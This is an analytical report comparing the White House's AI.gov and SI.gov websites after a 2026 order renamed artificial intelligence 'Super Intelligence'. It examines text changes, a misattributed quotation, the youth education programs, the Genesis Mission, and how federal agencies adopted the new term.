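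The SI.gov front page has no link to a page with the path /action-plan, so old citations of ai.gov/action-plan might lead to an error message. The White House could prevent this by redirecting that address to the copy of the plan on whitehouse.gov or by leaving the old page online.

### Registration of SI.gov

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the registry of .gov names. According to its guide *.Gov for executive branch federal agencies*, an agency requesting a name describes what the name is for, who will use the site and why it needs that name. The agency's chief information officer or head must approve the request, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, then reviews it. OMB can refuse a name or ask one agency to transfer a name to another.

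The guide allows agencies to use a generic name such as SI.gov for a broad government-wide effort, and national policy on the technology qualifies. But names should "generally" have at least three characters, and they should not be ambiguous. SI has only two, and it is also the abbreviation of the Smithsonian Institution and the International System of Units. The guide also discourages a second name for the same purpose, which SI.gov would be if the White House kept AI.gov running.

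None of this was likely to stop the White House. Two-letter federal domains are fairly common. A list that the End of Term project used in 2024 includes ic.gov at the CIA, ag.gov at the Department of Agriculture, ap.gov at the Department of Commerce and xd.gov at the Census Bureau. OMB is also part of the Executive Office of the President, so the reviewers would have been judging a request from their own organization or a closely related one.

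The registry has accommodated unusual requests before. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that aliens.gov and a second new address had launched while a lapse in funding kept the government from accepting requests for new names. Chris Butera, a CISA official, told the publication that the agency makes sure only verified government organizations receive .gov names but does not generally review how they use them.

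The registrant and registration date of SI.gov should be easy to find, because CISA updates its public list of all .gov names every day, according to its page *.Gov data*, and a bot watches for new ones. Reporters learned of techforce.gov this way, and the address opened onto a sign-in page labeled "National Design Studio", the name of a government web design unit, FedScoop reported. FedScoop also found in CISA's data that the Executive Office of the President had registered creators.gov, while the address showed only an error message. There seems to be no comparable report on SI.gov. The Executive Office is the most likely registrant, given that precedent and the site's content.

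It is also unclear whether anyone held SI.gov before. The two most obvious candidates, the Smithsonian and the Department of Commerce, apparently did not, at least in 2024. The End of Term list has only smithsonian.gov and itis.gov under the Smithsonian, which uses si.edu for email. Commerce, whose standards institute NIST is responsible for metric (SI) units in the United States, had dozens of names but not SI.gov. The name is also unrelated to .si, Slovenia's country domain. Amir (2026), in *Donald Trump's surprise "SI" announcement causes domain gold rush*, reported a more than hundredfold rise in interest in "super intelligence" names under .si.

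The registration date would be more informative than the registrant's name. If the White House obtained SI.gov before 29 September, it planned the new address alongside the order. A date in early October would suggest the idea came afterward, perhaps while staff were changing the wording on AI.gov.

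## The text of AI.gov and SI.gov compared

In October 2026 the White House changed the text of its AI website twice. It first replaced "AI" with "SI" in most places on AI.gov and put the title of the renaming order in the headline, but kept the old argument. About a week later it published a new front page on SI.gov that features the Genesis Mission, a science program, and doesn't mention the AI Action Plan.

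The two October copies each preserve the text of a front page. Only parts of the July 2025 version survive: a copy of the front page without its menu, a copy of the plan's page from August 2026, and quotations in the press. These sources agree with each other. On launch day TheWrap quoted AI.gov on "removing red tape and onerous regulation", on adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", and on the "new era of human flourishing" that victory would bring. All three passages were still on the plan's page thirteen months later, so the White House probably changed little on that page before the renaming.

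The only known copy of SI.gov is from 13 October, and the White House may have revised the page since.

| | AI.gov, July 2025 | AI.gov as relabeled, October 2026 | SI.gov, 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Probably "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan" | "President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan" | "America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" |
| Headline | "AI Action Plan" | "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" | "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." |
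| Description for search engines | Unknown | "SI initiatives" in four areas, the last being "youth education in artificial intelligence" | "Super Intelligence initiatives", with the Genesis Mission and two education programs as examples |
| Top menu | Unknown | Home, Education, Presidential Challenge | Pledge to America's Youth, News, The White House |
| Featured policies | The AI Action Plan, its three pillars and nine executive orders | The renaming order, in the headline | Three executive orders: the Genesis Mission, Data Center Infrastructure, The American SI Stack |
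| Program names | Presidential AI Challenge | AI Education, Presidential AI Challenge, Pledge to America's Youth | Genesis Mission, SI Education, Presidential SI Challenge, Pledge to America's Youth |

The July title is a guess based on the October one. The education programs may have had more space on the site in 2025 than the table shows. TheWrap found a section on the "upcoming" Presidential AI Challenge on launch day, and by September AI.gov also had a text on AI education.

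### The relabeled AI.gov

The White House edited the text of AI.gov lightly. The introduction still described a race to achieve "global dominance", now "in super intelligence", and still included the promise that "our Nation will win". The new term is lowercase there, so it looks like the ordinary technical term "superintelligence" written with a space.

The new headline is the title of the order that the White House had announced on 29 September. Other parts of the page didn't catch up:

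- Two of the three programs were still "AI Education" and "Presidential AI Challenge".
- The description, which search engines can show under a link, began with Trump's "SI initiatives" and ended with "artificial intelligence".
- The "Read the Executive Order" button still linked to ai.gov/action-plan.

The staff probably hadn't got to the two program names yet, since the White House used new names for both on SI.gov within days. Someone may instead have kept the old names deliberately for a legal reason, because both programs come from an executive order of April 2025 and the renaming order leaves earlier presidential actions as they are.

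That reason doesn't explain the description, an ordinary sentence that begins with the new term and ends with "artificial intelligence". A search for that phrase would have found it, and a search for "AI" would have found the program names. Apparently someone edited the page by hand without running either search.

The button is the oddest leftover, because its label referred to the September 2026 order but its link went to the address of the July 2025 plan. The White House may have put the text of the order at that address by then. A simpler explanation is that the label once matched the link and someone changed only the label.

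The name change was further behind on the inner pages. On 2 October, three days after the signing, the page for the White House's *Presidential AI Challenge* still had the old name. Much of its text dates from the launch, when TheWrap quoted the same lines about how early training would "demystify this technology". The White House promised at the launch that registration details would follow soon, and the page has since been updated to say that registration for the 2026 competition has closed.

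### The new argument on SI.gov

The White House kept the outline of its old introduction on SI.gov but rewrote nearly every clause.

| AI.gov as relabeled | SI.gov |
|---|---|
| "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence" | "a race for Super Intelligence" |
| "Whoever has the largest SI ecosystem" | "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem" |
| "broad economic and security benefits" | "the economic and security rewards" |
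| "our Nation will win" | "We intend to win it" |
| "ushering in a new Golden Age" | "aims to usher in a new golden age" |

The phrase "global dominance" no longer appears in the introduction, and two predictions are now worded as intentions. In 2025, the White House also used the phrase in the site's education text, which gave the goal as interesting young people in AI early, "enabling America to maintain global dominance in this technological revolution" (quoted in Independent Women, 2025). The front page of SI.gov describes the education program as bringing "SI literacy and training" to schoolchildren and their teachers, without mentioning dominance. The program's own page could still have the older sentence.

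The new wording is milder, and enough of the changes point the same way that the shift was probably deliberate. But it's weak evidence of a milder policy, because the White House still describes a race and still presents the site as the home of America's work to "lead the world" in the technology. "We intend to win it" also doesn't imply doubt in American politics. John F. Kennedy described going to the Moon in 1962 as a challenge "which we intend to win". Trump was more direct on the day AI.gov relaunched, when he said that America "is going to win" the AI race, according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025).

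The headline changed from a race for dominance *in* the technology to a race *for* the technology, a smaller change that affects the meaning more. People race for something they don't yet have, but under the renaming order's definition, which includes spam filters and forecasting formulas, the United States has had Super Intelligence for decades. The headline therefore makes sense only if "Super Intelligence" means what researchers mean by "superintelligence".

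Further down the same page, "SI" has to have its broader meaning again. The White House wants schools to become "SI ready" with "powerful tools available today", and says America is already "the Leader in SI". Under the headline's meaning, the government would be teaching children to use a superhuman intellect, and the country would be leading in something it was still racing to obtain. The same sentences would not have had this problem on AI.gov in 2025, since "artificial intelligence" covers both present and future tools.

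### What the front page features

The Genesis Mission is the clearest addition. It comes first among the three featured orders and also appears in the page's description and opening lines. The stored text contains a list of four names (Super Intelligence, the Genesis Mission, SI Education and the Presidential SI Challenge) three times in a row, which usually indicates text that scrolls across the screen. The plan's page on AI.gov similarly had "America's AI Action Plan" fourteen times under each pillar. If both were scrolling bands, the White House replaced the name of one document with the names of several programs.

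The front page of the relabeled AI.gov doesn't mention the Genesis Mission, so SI.gov's front page was probably the first to mention it, almost eleven months after Trump launched the program.

*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), a July press release from Kratsios's office at the White House, describes an effort that began at the Department of Energy and now involves more than 15 agencies. SI.gov puts the number at 15. It lists the program under 24 November 2025, the date of the original order, but describes it as it stood in 2026.

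The other two featured orders, both from 23 July 2025, cover data center permits and technology exports. Their official titles begin with "Accelerating" and "Promoting", which describe instructions to agencies. On SI.gov, the White House describes both as already happening, writing that permitting "moves faster" and that America "exports its full technology stack". It gives no figures for either.

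The front page omits a third order that Trump signed that day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It also omits the renaming order, although the White House had put that order in the headline of AI.gov a week earlier.

The three orders correspond to the three pillars of the AI Action Plan. The Genesis Mission fits the pillar on innovation, where the plan's page listed "Invest in AI-Enabled Science" and "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets". Data centers belong under infrastructure, and exports under diplomacy and security. The relabeled AI.gov used nearly the same division in its description: innovation, infrastructure, international engagement and youth education. The match may be deliberate, or the pillars may be broad enough to fit almost any AI policy. The new front page covers the same topics as the old one, with examples in place of the pillars.

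The White House also added a counter for executive orders on Super Intelligence "across President Trump's two terms". The counter's final value is unknown because the copy contains only what appears to be its starting value. If the White House counted orders as it did on AI.gov, the total would be at least eleven: the nine orders on the old list, the Genesis Mission order and the renaming order.

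Less changed for participants. Both October pages include the same three education initiatives, which take up much of SI.gov under the heading "Raising the next generation of American innovators". Both pages offer email updates. The stored text of SI.gov has no photograph of Trump or presidential seal, both of which were on AI.gov, but such copies often leave out background images.

The top menu is new, and all three of its links lead to whitehouse.gov. SI.gov seems to consist of a front page and two inner pages, one on education and one on the student competition. The White House describes the site as "America's home for Super Intelligence policy", but the front page doesn't link to any policy documents, including the texts of the three orders it features.

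### The place of the AI Action Plan

The White House began removing the plan from view before SI.gov opened. In early October 2026 the renaming order replaced the plan in the headline of AI.gov. On 2 October the footer of the Presidential AI Challenge page linked to a PDF of the plan, but the footer of the relabeled front page does not. On the relabeled page, the plan remained only in the site's title and behind the mislabeled button, and SI.gov dropped both references.

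The plan probably isn't on an inner page of SI.gov either. The site's footer lists only three pages: Home, Education and Presidential Challenge. One of the two inner pages could mention the plan or link to the PDF, as the competition page on AI.gov did. But pages on one site usually share a footer, and the footer on SI.gov's front page doesn't link to the plan. The White House could also have kept a page at si.gov/action-plan without linking to it.

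Whitehouse.gov has a copy of the full 28-page document, but visitors lost the summary on AI.gov. The summary had a short introduction to each pillar and 30 headings for the document's recommendations, and it was much easier to read than the PDF.

The White House hasn't explained the omission. One likely reason is the title "America's AI Action Plan", which the renaming order didn't change. The visible text on the front page of SI.gov doesn't contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and listing the plan would have put "AI" back. The abbreviation remains only in the address of the link to the education pledge, which ends in "edai".

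This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the White House was willing to use a new name for the plan. The title of the relabeled AI.gov refers to an "SI Strategy and Action Plan", a name that the published plan doesn't have. The plan's age may also have mattered. By October it was almost fifteen months old, and the administration had newer things to show, one of them backed by billions of dollars. Still, the featured orders suggest that the White House hadn't abandoned the plan.

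### New names for earlier actions

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". SI.gov lists it beside that date as "The American SI Stack". No order has that name, and the government still called the technology "AI" in July 2025.

The heading is better read as a label in a newly written text, where the renaming order allows and perhaps requires the new term. The heading next to it, "Data Center Infrastructure", is also a shortened version of an official title, and readers would not take it as a change to the order it refers to. If the White House meant the first heading as a title, it's wrong, because earlier presidential actions keep their wording.

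The label is still misleading, because a researcher who searches the Federal Register for an "American SI Stack" order from 2025 won't find one. A link to the official text, or the official title in smaller type below the heading, would have solved this. SI.gov's front page has neither.

The same thing happened to the Genesis Mission, which SI.gov describes as the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. The White House had described the program in terms of AI from the start, in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), which quotes Kratsios on "harnessing the power of AI". In July 2026, ten weeks before the renaming, the program was still described as "a national effort to harness AI for science". The program kept its name, and only the description changed. That description is running text, so the renaming order clearly covers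 it.

The education programs are a harder case, because the White House changed their names. Independent Women reported on a September 2025 meeting of the "White House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Education", which appears on SI.gov as the "White House Task Force SI Education". The missing "on" may be due to haste or a line break in the design. The "Presidential AI Challenge" is now the "Presidential SI Challenge". An executive order that leaves earlier orders unchanged doesn't obviously rename the bodies and competitions they set up. The president can rename both, and would probably consider the website sufficient notice.

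The White House revised other accounts of the past in the same way. *Lead the World in SI*, an issue page on the White House's main website, says Trump has attracted "$90 billion in groundbreaking SI and energy investments in Pennsylvania". These are presumably the investments connected with a July 2025 summit in Pittsburgh, which was then an "artificial intelligence and energy summit", according to a photo caption in TheWrap's report on AI.gov. Whoever rewrote the page seems to have replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout and changed nothing else. The new wording is accurate under the order's definition, but a reader could easily think the investments were in something more advanced than AI.

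### Vance's sentence under Trump's name

Both October pages end with a quotation that the White House credits to Trump. On SI.gov it reads "The United States of America is the Leader in SI". The relabeled AI.gov had a longer version, which continued with "our administration plans to keep it that way".

In a speech to world leaders in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The United States of America is the leader in AI ..." *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI* (Garver, 2025) reported those words the same day, and an editorial by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, has the same wording. Garver's report was also for VOA, so the two records aren't fully independent, but they give no reason to doubt the wording or that Vance said it.

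Apart from the capitalization of "Leader", the version on AI.gov differs from the 19-word sentence in only one word, with "SI" in place of "AI". No report of Trump saying either version has turned up, though he could have borrowed the line from Vance at some point. The shorter version is so generic that he could also have come up with it independently in September 2026, when he was promoting the new term. The match in the longer version is too close for coincidence, and "our administration" sounds more like a vice president, since presidents tend to say "my".

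AI.gov may have credited Trump with Vance's sentence about AI before October 2026, since whoever relabeled the site mostly swapped words in place. An image directly below the attribution dates from 16 July 2025, a week before the relaunch, which suggests that this part of the page existed from the start. In that case, the misattribution was a mistake or a liberty from 2025, and the renaming added a second error by changing the term in the quotation.

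Changing "AI" to "SI" in a quotation is harder to excuse than using the new names for programs, because a quotation records what someone said. No known provision of the renaming order calls for agencies to alter quotations. Writers usually put the new word in square brackets or choose a different quotation. The White House had a genuine Trump quotation on the same theme from the day AI.gov relaunched, "America is the country that started the AI race", but it also contains the term "AI".

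The White House shortened the quotation for SI.gov, removing the half that most clearly points to Vance. It probably did this because short quotations look better in large type. Someone who had noticed the error would presumably have corrected the name.

### Safety and risk

In 2025 the White House covered the dangers of AI on the plan's page, not on the front page of AI.gov. Of the 30 headings there, seven concern safety or security risks, on a generous count:

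- research on interpretability, control and robustness, which means understanding how a model produces its answers, keeping it within limits that people set, and making sure it copes with unusual or hostile inputs
- an "evaluations ecosystem", or a supply of good tests for AI systems
- cybersecurity for critical infrastructure
- AI technologies that are "secure-by-design", with protections built in from the beginning
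- the government's ability to respond to AI incidents
- government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models, the most advanced ones
- biosecurity, or protection against dangerous biological agents

The page had only the headings, so visitors had to read the PDF to learn what the government would do. TheWrap's summary of the site at the launch included "promoting the ethical use of AI", but none of the headings mentions ethics. The phrase was probably the reporter's paraphrase.

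The relabeled front page of AI.gov doesn't mention safety or risk. If the plan's page was still there, a visitor could have reached the seven headings through the button, but would have had no reason to expect a link to an executive order to lead to them.

SI.gov has one passing reference, in a line about the range of Trump's orders, where the White House mentions "frontier security in 2026". This presumably means an order on the security of the most advanced models, which isn't among the three orders on the page. The "security rewards" in the introduction are the advantages to a country that wins the race.

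The White House cut little about safety from the front page in October, because AI.gov's front page had almost nothing on the subject. But one level below it, AI.gov had a page that listed control, evaluation and biosecurity as federal priorities, and SI.gov apparently has no equivalent. The omission is more noticeable under the new name, because worries about losing control of AI are largely about superintelligence in the technical sense, and the headline encourages readers to understand the word that way.

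The absence of the seven headings fits the administration's approach to AI, which predates both the plan and the renaming. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had gone to Paris to shift the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity". The line at the bottom of SI.gov comes from that speech. But the plan came five months after Paris and included the headings, so the shift in emphasis doesn't fully explain why the new site lacks them. They may simply have been removed along with the rest of the plan.

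## Official records of the programs on the site

The White House was already running all four programs on SI.gov before it changed their names or descriptions. Their founding documents have not changed, and nothing in the available records suggests that the renaming altered any rules, budgets or eligibility. The student competition added an award for schools in October 2026, but this was probably a normal second-year addition.

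Program records are good evidence on rules, money and dates, which agencies have to put in writing so that people can apply. They rarely show why someone chose a name, and they can't show how a name affects participants, because a student who lost interest after reading "Super Intelligence" would not appear in them.

### The education task force

The task force and the competition both come from Executive Order 14277, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth", which Trump signed on 23 April 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* that the order made AI literacy federal policy to keep the country competitive, and that it also covers teacher training.

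The order puts the director of OSTP, currently Kratsios, in charge of the task force. Its members include the secretaries of education, labor, energy and agriculture and the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and science education. The task force coordinates agencies that have their own staff and money, so renaming it wouldn't directly affect any budget.

There are few public records of the task force. First Lady Melania Trump took part in its White House meeting on 4 September 2025 (Prothero and Langreo, 2025, *Melania Trump Issues an AI Challenge for Students*). The Education Department has separately issued guidance on how schools can use federal grants for AI projects. There is no known record of a meeting or new duty since 29 September 2026. The only known change is the name on SI.gov, which is poor evidence of whether the task force is still active.

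### The Presidential AI Challenge of 2026

The competition has much better records. The White House's *Presidential AI Challenge Guidebook for Participation* (2025) is dated 26 August 2025. In the White House's launch statement, *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* (2025), the First Lady called the Challenge "the first step" in giving young people a basic understanding of AI.

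The Energy Department seems to do most of the administration. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, published a page on the 2026 round with a contact address at the department's Office of Science. The official rules are on the website of the department's Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE).

The rules set out two tracks for students. In one, teams wrote a proposal for using AI to solve a problem in their community, and in the other they built something, such as an app or a website. Educators had their own track, for new ways of teaching AI or teaching with it. The White House suggested topics such as safer schools, cheaper housing and healthier meal plans.

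| Group | Who could enter | Prize for national champions |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary, kindergarten to grade 5 | Classes or groups led by an adult | $10,000 for the school or group |
| Middle school, grades 6–8 | One to four students with a supervising adult | $10,000 per team member |
| High school, grades 9–12 | One to four students with a supervising adult | $10,000 per team member |
| Educators | One to three teachers, including homeschool educators | $10,000 per team member |

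Each team submitted a document of up to ten pages describing its project in at least 500 words. Teams had to credit any AI tools they used, and children needed a parent's permission to take part. Every team that followed the rules received a certificate, whether or not it competed for prizes.

Only the prize competition had a citizenship condition. Middle and high school students, their supervising adults and the educators had to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. In the elementary group, the condition applied only to the adult leader.

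The competition had seven categories: two tracks for each of the three student age groups, and one for educators. In each category, 43 states could have one champion and the seven states with the largest delegations in the House of Representatives could have two. The District of Columbia could have one, and the US territories shared one. This allowed 59 champions per category (43 + 14 + 2), or 413 in all. Contests in five regions reduced the field to at most 35, and the final in Washington reduced it to seven.

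The cash involved was small, at most $210,000 if the supervising adults didn't count as team members. Of that, the four middle and high school champions could receive up to $160,000 between them, the two elementary groups $20,000 and the educators $30,000. Champions at every level also received gift cards and cloud computing credits.

THE Journal's *Presidential AI Challenge Seeks Innovative AI Solutions for Learning and Community* (2025) gave 20 January 2026 as the project deadline, 16 March as the date for state champions, 27 March to 13 April for the regional contests, and June for the national final.

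The round took place broadly as planned. In June, the First Lady presented awards to six national champion student teams, one for each student category in the rules, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America's Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026). The White House said more than 20,000 students took part, from all 50 states and from 49 schools run by the Defense Department. That is about one for every 2,500 of the roughly 50 million students in American public schools.

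### The Presidential SI Challenge of 2027

Melania Trump launched the next round under the new name in mid-October 2026. Alwihda Info's *États-Unis : Melania Trump lance le Défi présidentiel de la super-intelligence 2027* (2026) reported the launch on 14 October, a day or two after SI.gov apparently opened. The front page of SI.gov already invited schools "to become SI ready", which matches the award she announced for schools. The White House may well have timed the site's opening to coincide with the launch.

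ORISE gives the reason for the new name, which is unusual among these programs. After describing the order of 29 September, ORISE writes that "therefore, moving forward," the competition is the Presidential SI Challenge. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's Push To Replace 'Artificial Intelligence' Reaches Melania's 2027 Student Competition* (2026) credited the First Lady with the renaming. She could have announced a change that the order prompted, so both accounts could be right. The order protects earlier presidential actions, but the organizers apparently didn't consider that reason enough to keep the old name.

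ORISE also changed its history of the program to say that the April 2025 order directed the creation of the "Presidential SI Challenge", although the order used the name "Presidential AI Challenge". On 2 October the White House was still sending visitors to an ORISE address ending in "ai-challenge", but the pages that Giella linked to in November have "si-challenge" in their addresses.

| | 2026 round | 2027 round |
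|---|---|---|
| Founding order | Executive Order 14277 | Executive Order 14277 |
| Launch | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Who can take part | Students from kindergarten to grade 12, and educators | The same groups, and schools seeking the new award |
| Student task | Study, develop or use AI to address a community problem | Explore, develop or apply SI to address a community problem |
| Known deadlines | Projects due 20 January 2026 | Schools sign up by 18 December 2026 and finish their milestones by 30 April 2027 |
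| Awards | Certificates, gift cards, cloud credits and $10,000 national prizes | An award at the White House for winners, and a Seal for schools |
| Participation | More than 20,000 students | Not yet known |

It is unclear whether the $10,000 prizes, the team sizes and the citizenship condition carry over. A change in any of them would affect participants more than the new name does. Organizers often adjust a competition after its first year, so connecting such a change to the renaming would require separate evidence.

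The competition's purpose has hardly changed. ORISE's description of the 2027 round follows the 2025 guidebook almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still places the competition during the nation's celebration of 250 years of independence, although that anniversary was in July 2026. It also keeps the goal of "maintaining America's global dominance", a phrase the White House removed from the introduction on its own front page. This is another reason not to read much into SI.gov's milder wording.

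The 2027 text omits one phrase from the guidebook, the promise that early training would "demystify this technology". Someone may have cut it for length. The promise would also have fit awkwardly with the grander name the government had just given the technology.

### The Seal for schools

The new award is the First Lady Seal of SI Readiness. A school earns it by completing milestones, some simple and some complex, and submitting evidence. According to Alwihda Info, it recognizes schools that prepare students and teachers to use the technology responsibly. It is separate from the team contest, so a school could presumably earn it without a winning project.

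The Seal's name reflects the renaming, but the organizers probably planned the award before then, as a seal of "AI readiness". Only about two weeks passed between the order and the launch, which is very little time to invent an award, write the milestones and set up a way for schools to submit evidence. There is no known earlier draft to confirm that the plan predates the renaming.

The 2027 round started about seven weeks later in the school year than the 2026 round, and the records give no reason for the later start. The organizers may have spent some of that time rewriting materials after the order. They may also have simply chosen a different calendar, especially as the first final did not take place until June.

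### Federal money for the Challenge

On 27 October NSF invited some of its grant holders to apply for extra money to support the 2027 Challenge. They could apply if they had "SI-related" projects in NSF's education directorate or were in a program on hands-on learning in new technologies. The announcement gives no total amount.

The opportunity was new, but NSF had provided this kind of support before. Monya Ruffin, acting head of its education directorate, said NSF would "continue its support". During the 2026 round, NSF backed several teams that advanced, including one that North Carolina State University sponsored. Carrie Robledo, a second-grade teacher in North Carolina, had benefited from the same type of funding. She became the national champion among educators with "AI Insect Detectives", a project that uses local insects to teach machine learning.

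The phrase "SI-related" could confuse applicants, since NSF awarded many of these grants before the government used the term. The wording shouldn't change who qualifies, because under the order, an AI education project from 2024 is now an SI education project. The competition's 2026 rules were just as broad, letting teams use decision trees and expert systems, both decades old, as well as language models.

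The 2027 participation figures won't be a good test of the new name, because the First Lady's publicity, word of mouth from the previous round and the new Seal could all raise the number of entries, and the later start could lower it. Surveying some teachers about an "AI Challenge" and others about an "SI Challenge" would provide better evidence.

Educators may not care much either way. Tracy Weeks, who directs education policy at the software company Instructure, told Giella she supports the program's aim of making students and teachers more comfortable with "AI". She was more concerned with how schools can prepare children for the technology while limiting screen time and keeping them safe.

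### The Pledge to America's Youth

The Pledge is a set of voluntary promises by companies and other organizations to support AI education. It has no executive order of its own, though Executive Order 14277 called for public-private partnerships of this kind. The White House announced it on 30 June 2025 with more than 60 signatories, who promised resources such as funding, teaching materials, technology and teacher training.

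By late August the White House guidebook reported more than 100 organizations in its education partnerships and gave the address of the Pledge's page, so that is probably how many had signed the Pledge. No count from after the renaming has turned up. The number of signatories is a weak measure of the program's size, because a company that offers one online course counts the same as one that trains thousands of teachers. A record of what each signatory had delivered would be more useful.

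The Pledge has no prizes or annual deadline, so the new terminology could affect it even less than the other programs. On SI.gov the White House describes the signatories as "committing resources to SI education", although the original signatories made their promises about AI education. The Pledge's page stayed at the same whitehouse.gov address, which AI.gov and SI.gov both link to.

### The Genesis Mission

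Trump created the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. The order directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform from the supercomputers, scientific data and research facilities at its 17 national laboratories. Researchers are to use it to train scientific models and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, leads the effort across the government and coordinates the other agencies, which can contribute data, facilities and research programs. Companies and universities join through research agreements, and the order calls for rules on security, data access and ownership of the results.

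SI.gov's figure of 15 agencies is slightly lower than the "more than 15" in the July press release from Kratsios's office. It's more likely that someone rounded the number down for the website than that an agency left in between, since there is no other sign of a departure. SI.gov also mentions the Energy Department's laboratories separately, so the department itself may not be among the 15. The front page of SI.gov doesn't name the agencies, so this can't be checked there.

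The program's funding also predates the new term, since Kratsios's office announced the more than $5 billion in July. The order does not appear to have caused any change in the program's budget, leadership or rules. The clearest change is in how agencies describe the program, though the Energy Department has used both "AI" and "SI" in its grant announcements.

### Programs missing from the home page

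Executive Order 14277 isn't among the three orders featured on SI.gov, yet the White House promotes the task force and the competition that it created directly below them. An omission from the page is therefore poor evidence that a policy has ended. Several other policies and programs from 2025 are also missing:

- **The AI Action Plan** is still on whitehouse.gov as a PDF. The White House had an "Action Plan" link in AI.gov's top menu on 2 October but not in the menu of the relabeled front page. ORISE's rules for the 2026 Challenge tied the competition to the plan's pillar on innovation, while its description of the 2027 round doesn't mention the plan.
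- **"Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government"**, one of the orders of 23 July 2025, sets conditions for the language models that agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget followed it with instructions to agencies in December 2025. An executive order stays in force until a president revokes it or a court blocks it, and there is no report of either.
- **"Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence"**, from January 2025, is the order that set out Trump's overall policy. On SI.gov the White House refers only to "clearing barriers in January 2025", without giving the title.
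- **The Education Department's guidance** on grants for AI projects was never a White House program. Giella still described it in November 2026 as part of the federal effort to bring AI into schools.
- **USAi**, GSA's tool platform, already had its own address, so the move to SI.gov didn't affect where federal employees could find it.

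## How other federal websites carried out the order

Most agencies seem to have adopted the new term, but AI.gov is the only federal website known to have moved to a new domain to match it. Other agencies rewrote text, renamed an office or changed the last part of a web address, and several still have "AI" on pages they have updated.

### The White House's own pages

The White House was slower than some of its agencies. Within nine weeks of the signing, the menu entry "Lead the World in AI" on its website became "Lead the World in SI", while the "AI.Gov" link kept its name. The first entry links to an address ending in "tech-innovation", so only its label needed changing.

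The evidence for AI.gov is better. On 8 October Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Early that afternoon Scribner (2026), in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*, noted that AI.gov and OSTP's own page still used the old term. Later that day, Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) reported that the AI.gov homepage now read "SI.gov" in oversized type. But the address was still AI.gov, and SI.gov led to an error page.

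Raw Story was apparently relaying an updated version of Scribner's article, so the two reports aren't independent. Both fit the technical traces, which date the "SI GOV" logos to 6 October and the separate SI.gov project to 12 October. The relabeled AI.gov therefore probably went online on 8 October, two days later than the logos alone suggested. The White House must have had the new version nearly ready, and Trump's post or Scribner's request for comment may have prompted someone to publish it. The page could also have changed before Scribner's article came out, since the relabeled version still had "AI Education" on it.

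OSTP's page, which still used the old term, was more awkward because the office's director, Kratsios, has to propose a legal definition of the new one.

### What other agencies did

The State Department began changing its terminology before the order was issued. According to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed staff of the bureau that oversees American missions to the UN and other international bodies on 22 September, shortly after Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly. He told them to replace "all references" to artificial intelligence in their documents and positions. The next day, American representatives used "SI" at a Security Council meeting.

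By 20 October the instruction covered the whole State Department. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* on an internal cable that extends the term "super intelligence" to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged. These exceptions match the most natural reading of the order. Official titles aren't on the published list of materials the order covers, so the department may have gone slightly further than the order required.

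NIST also acted quickly, renaming its topic page the day after the signing. By 2 October it had posted a notice, quoted by Wiley Rein, that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term. The topic page's address changed too. The menu on a news page published in August (NIST, 2026) listed "Artificial intelligence" at an address beginning with "artificial-", while the menu on a page published on 8 October (NIST, 2026) listed "Super intelligence" at nist.gov/super-intelligence. The description of the topic page's preview image still mentions "areas of AI".

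Internal documents and meeting recordings cited in Dinner (2026), *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, show senior NASA officials trying to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems while employees raised concerns. Scribner notes that the order sets no penalty for using the old term, so pressure from superiors is probably the main reason agencies have moved so quickly.

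The Defense Department took longer. On 13 November, more than six weeks after the signing, Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that the department had renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and not a good source on the Pentagon, but the report is probably right because Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) covered the rebranding there five days later.

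### Newsweek's survey

Newsweek published the broadest survey of agency pages, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), on 6 December. Giella found that officials had mostly complied with the order, but that memos and explanatory pages at some of the largest departments used both terms.

On its page about Pax Silica, an economic security initiative to strengthen the global supply chain for AI, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The October cable covered websites, so these uses look like oversights, unless they are in quotations or in the names of earlier documents.

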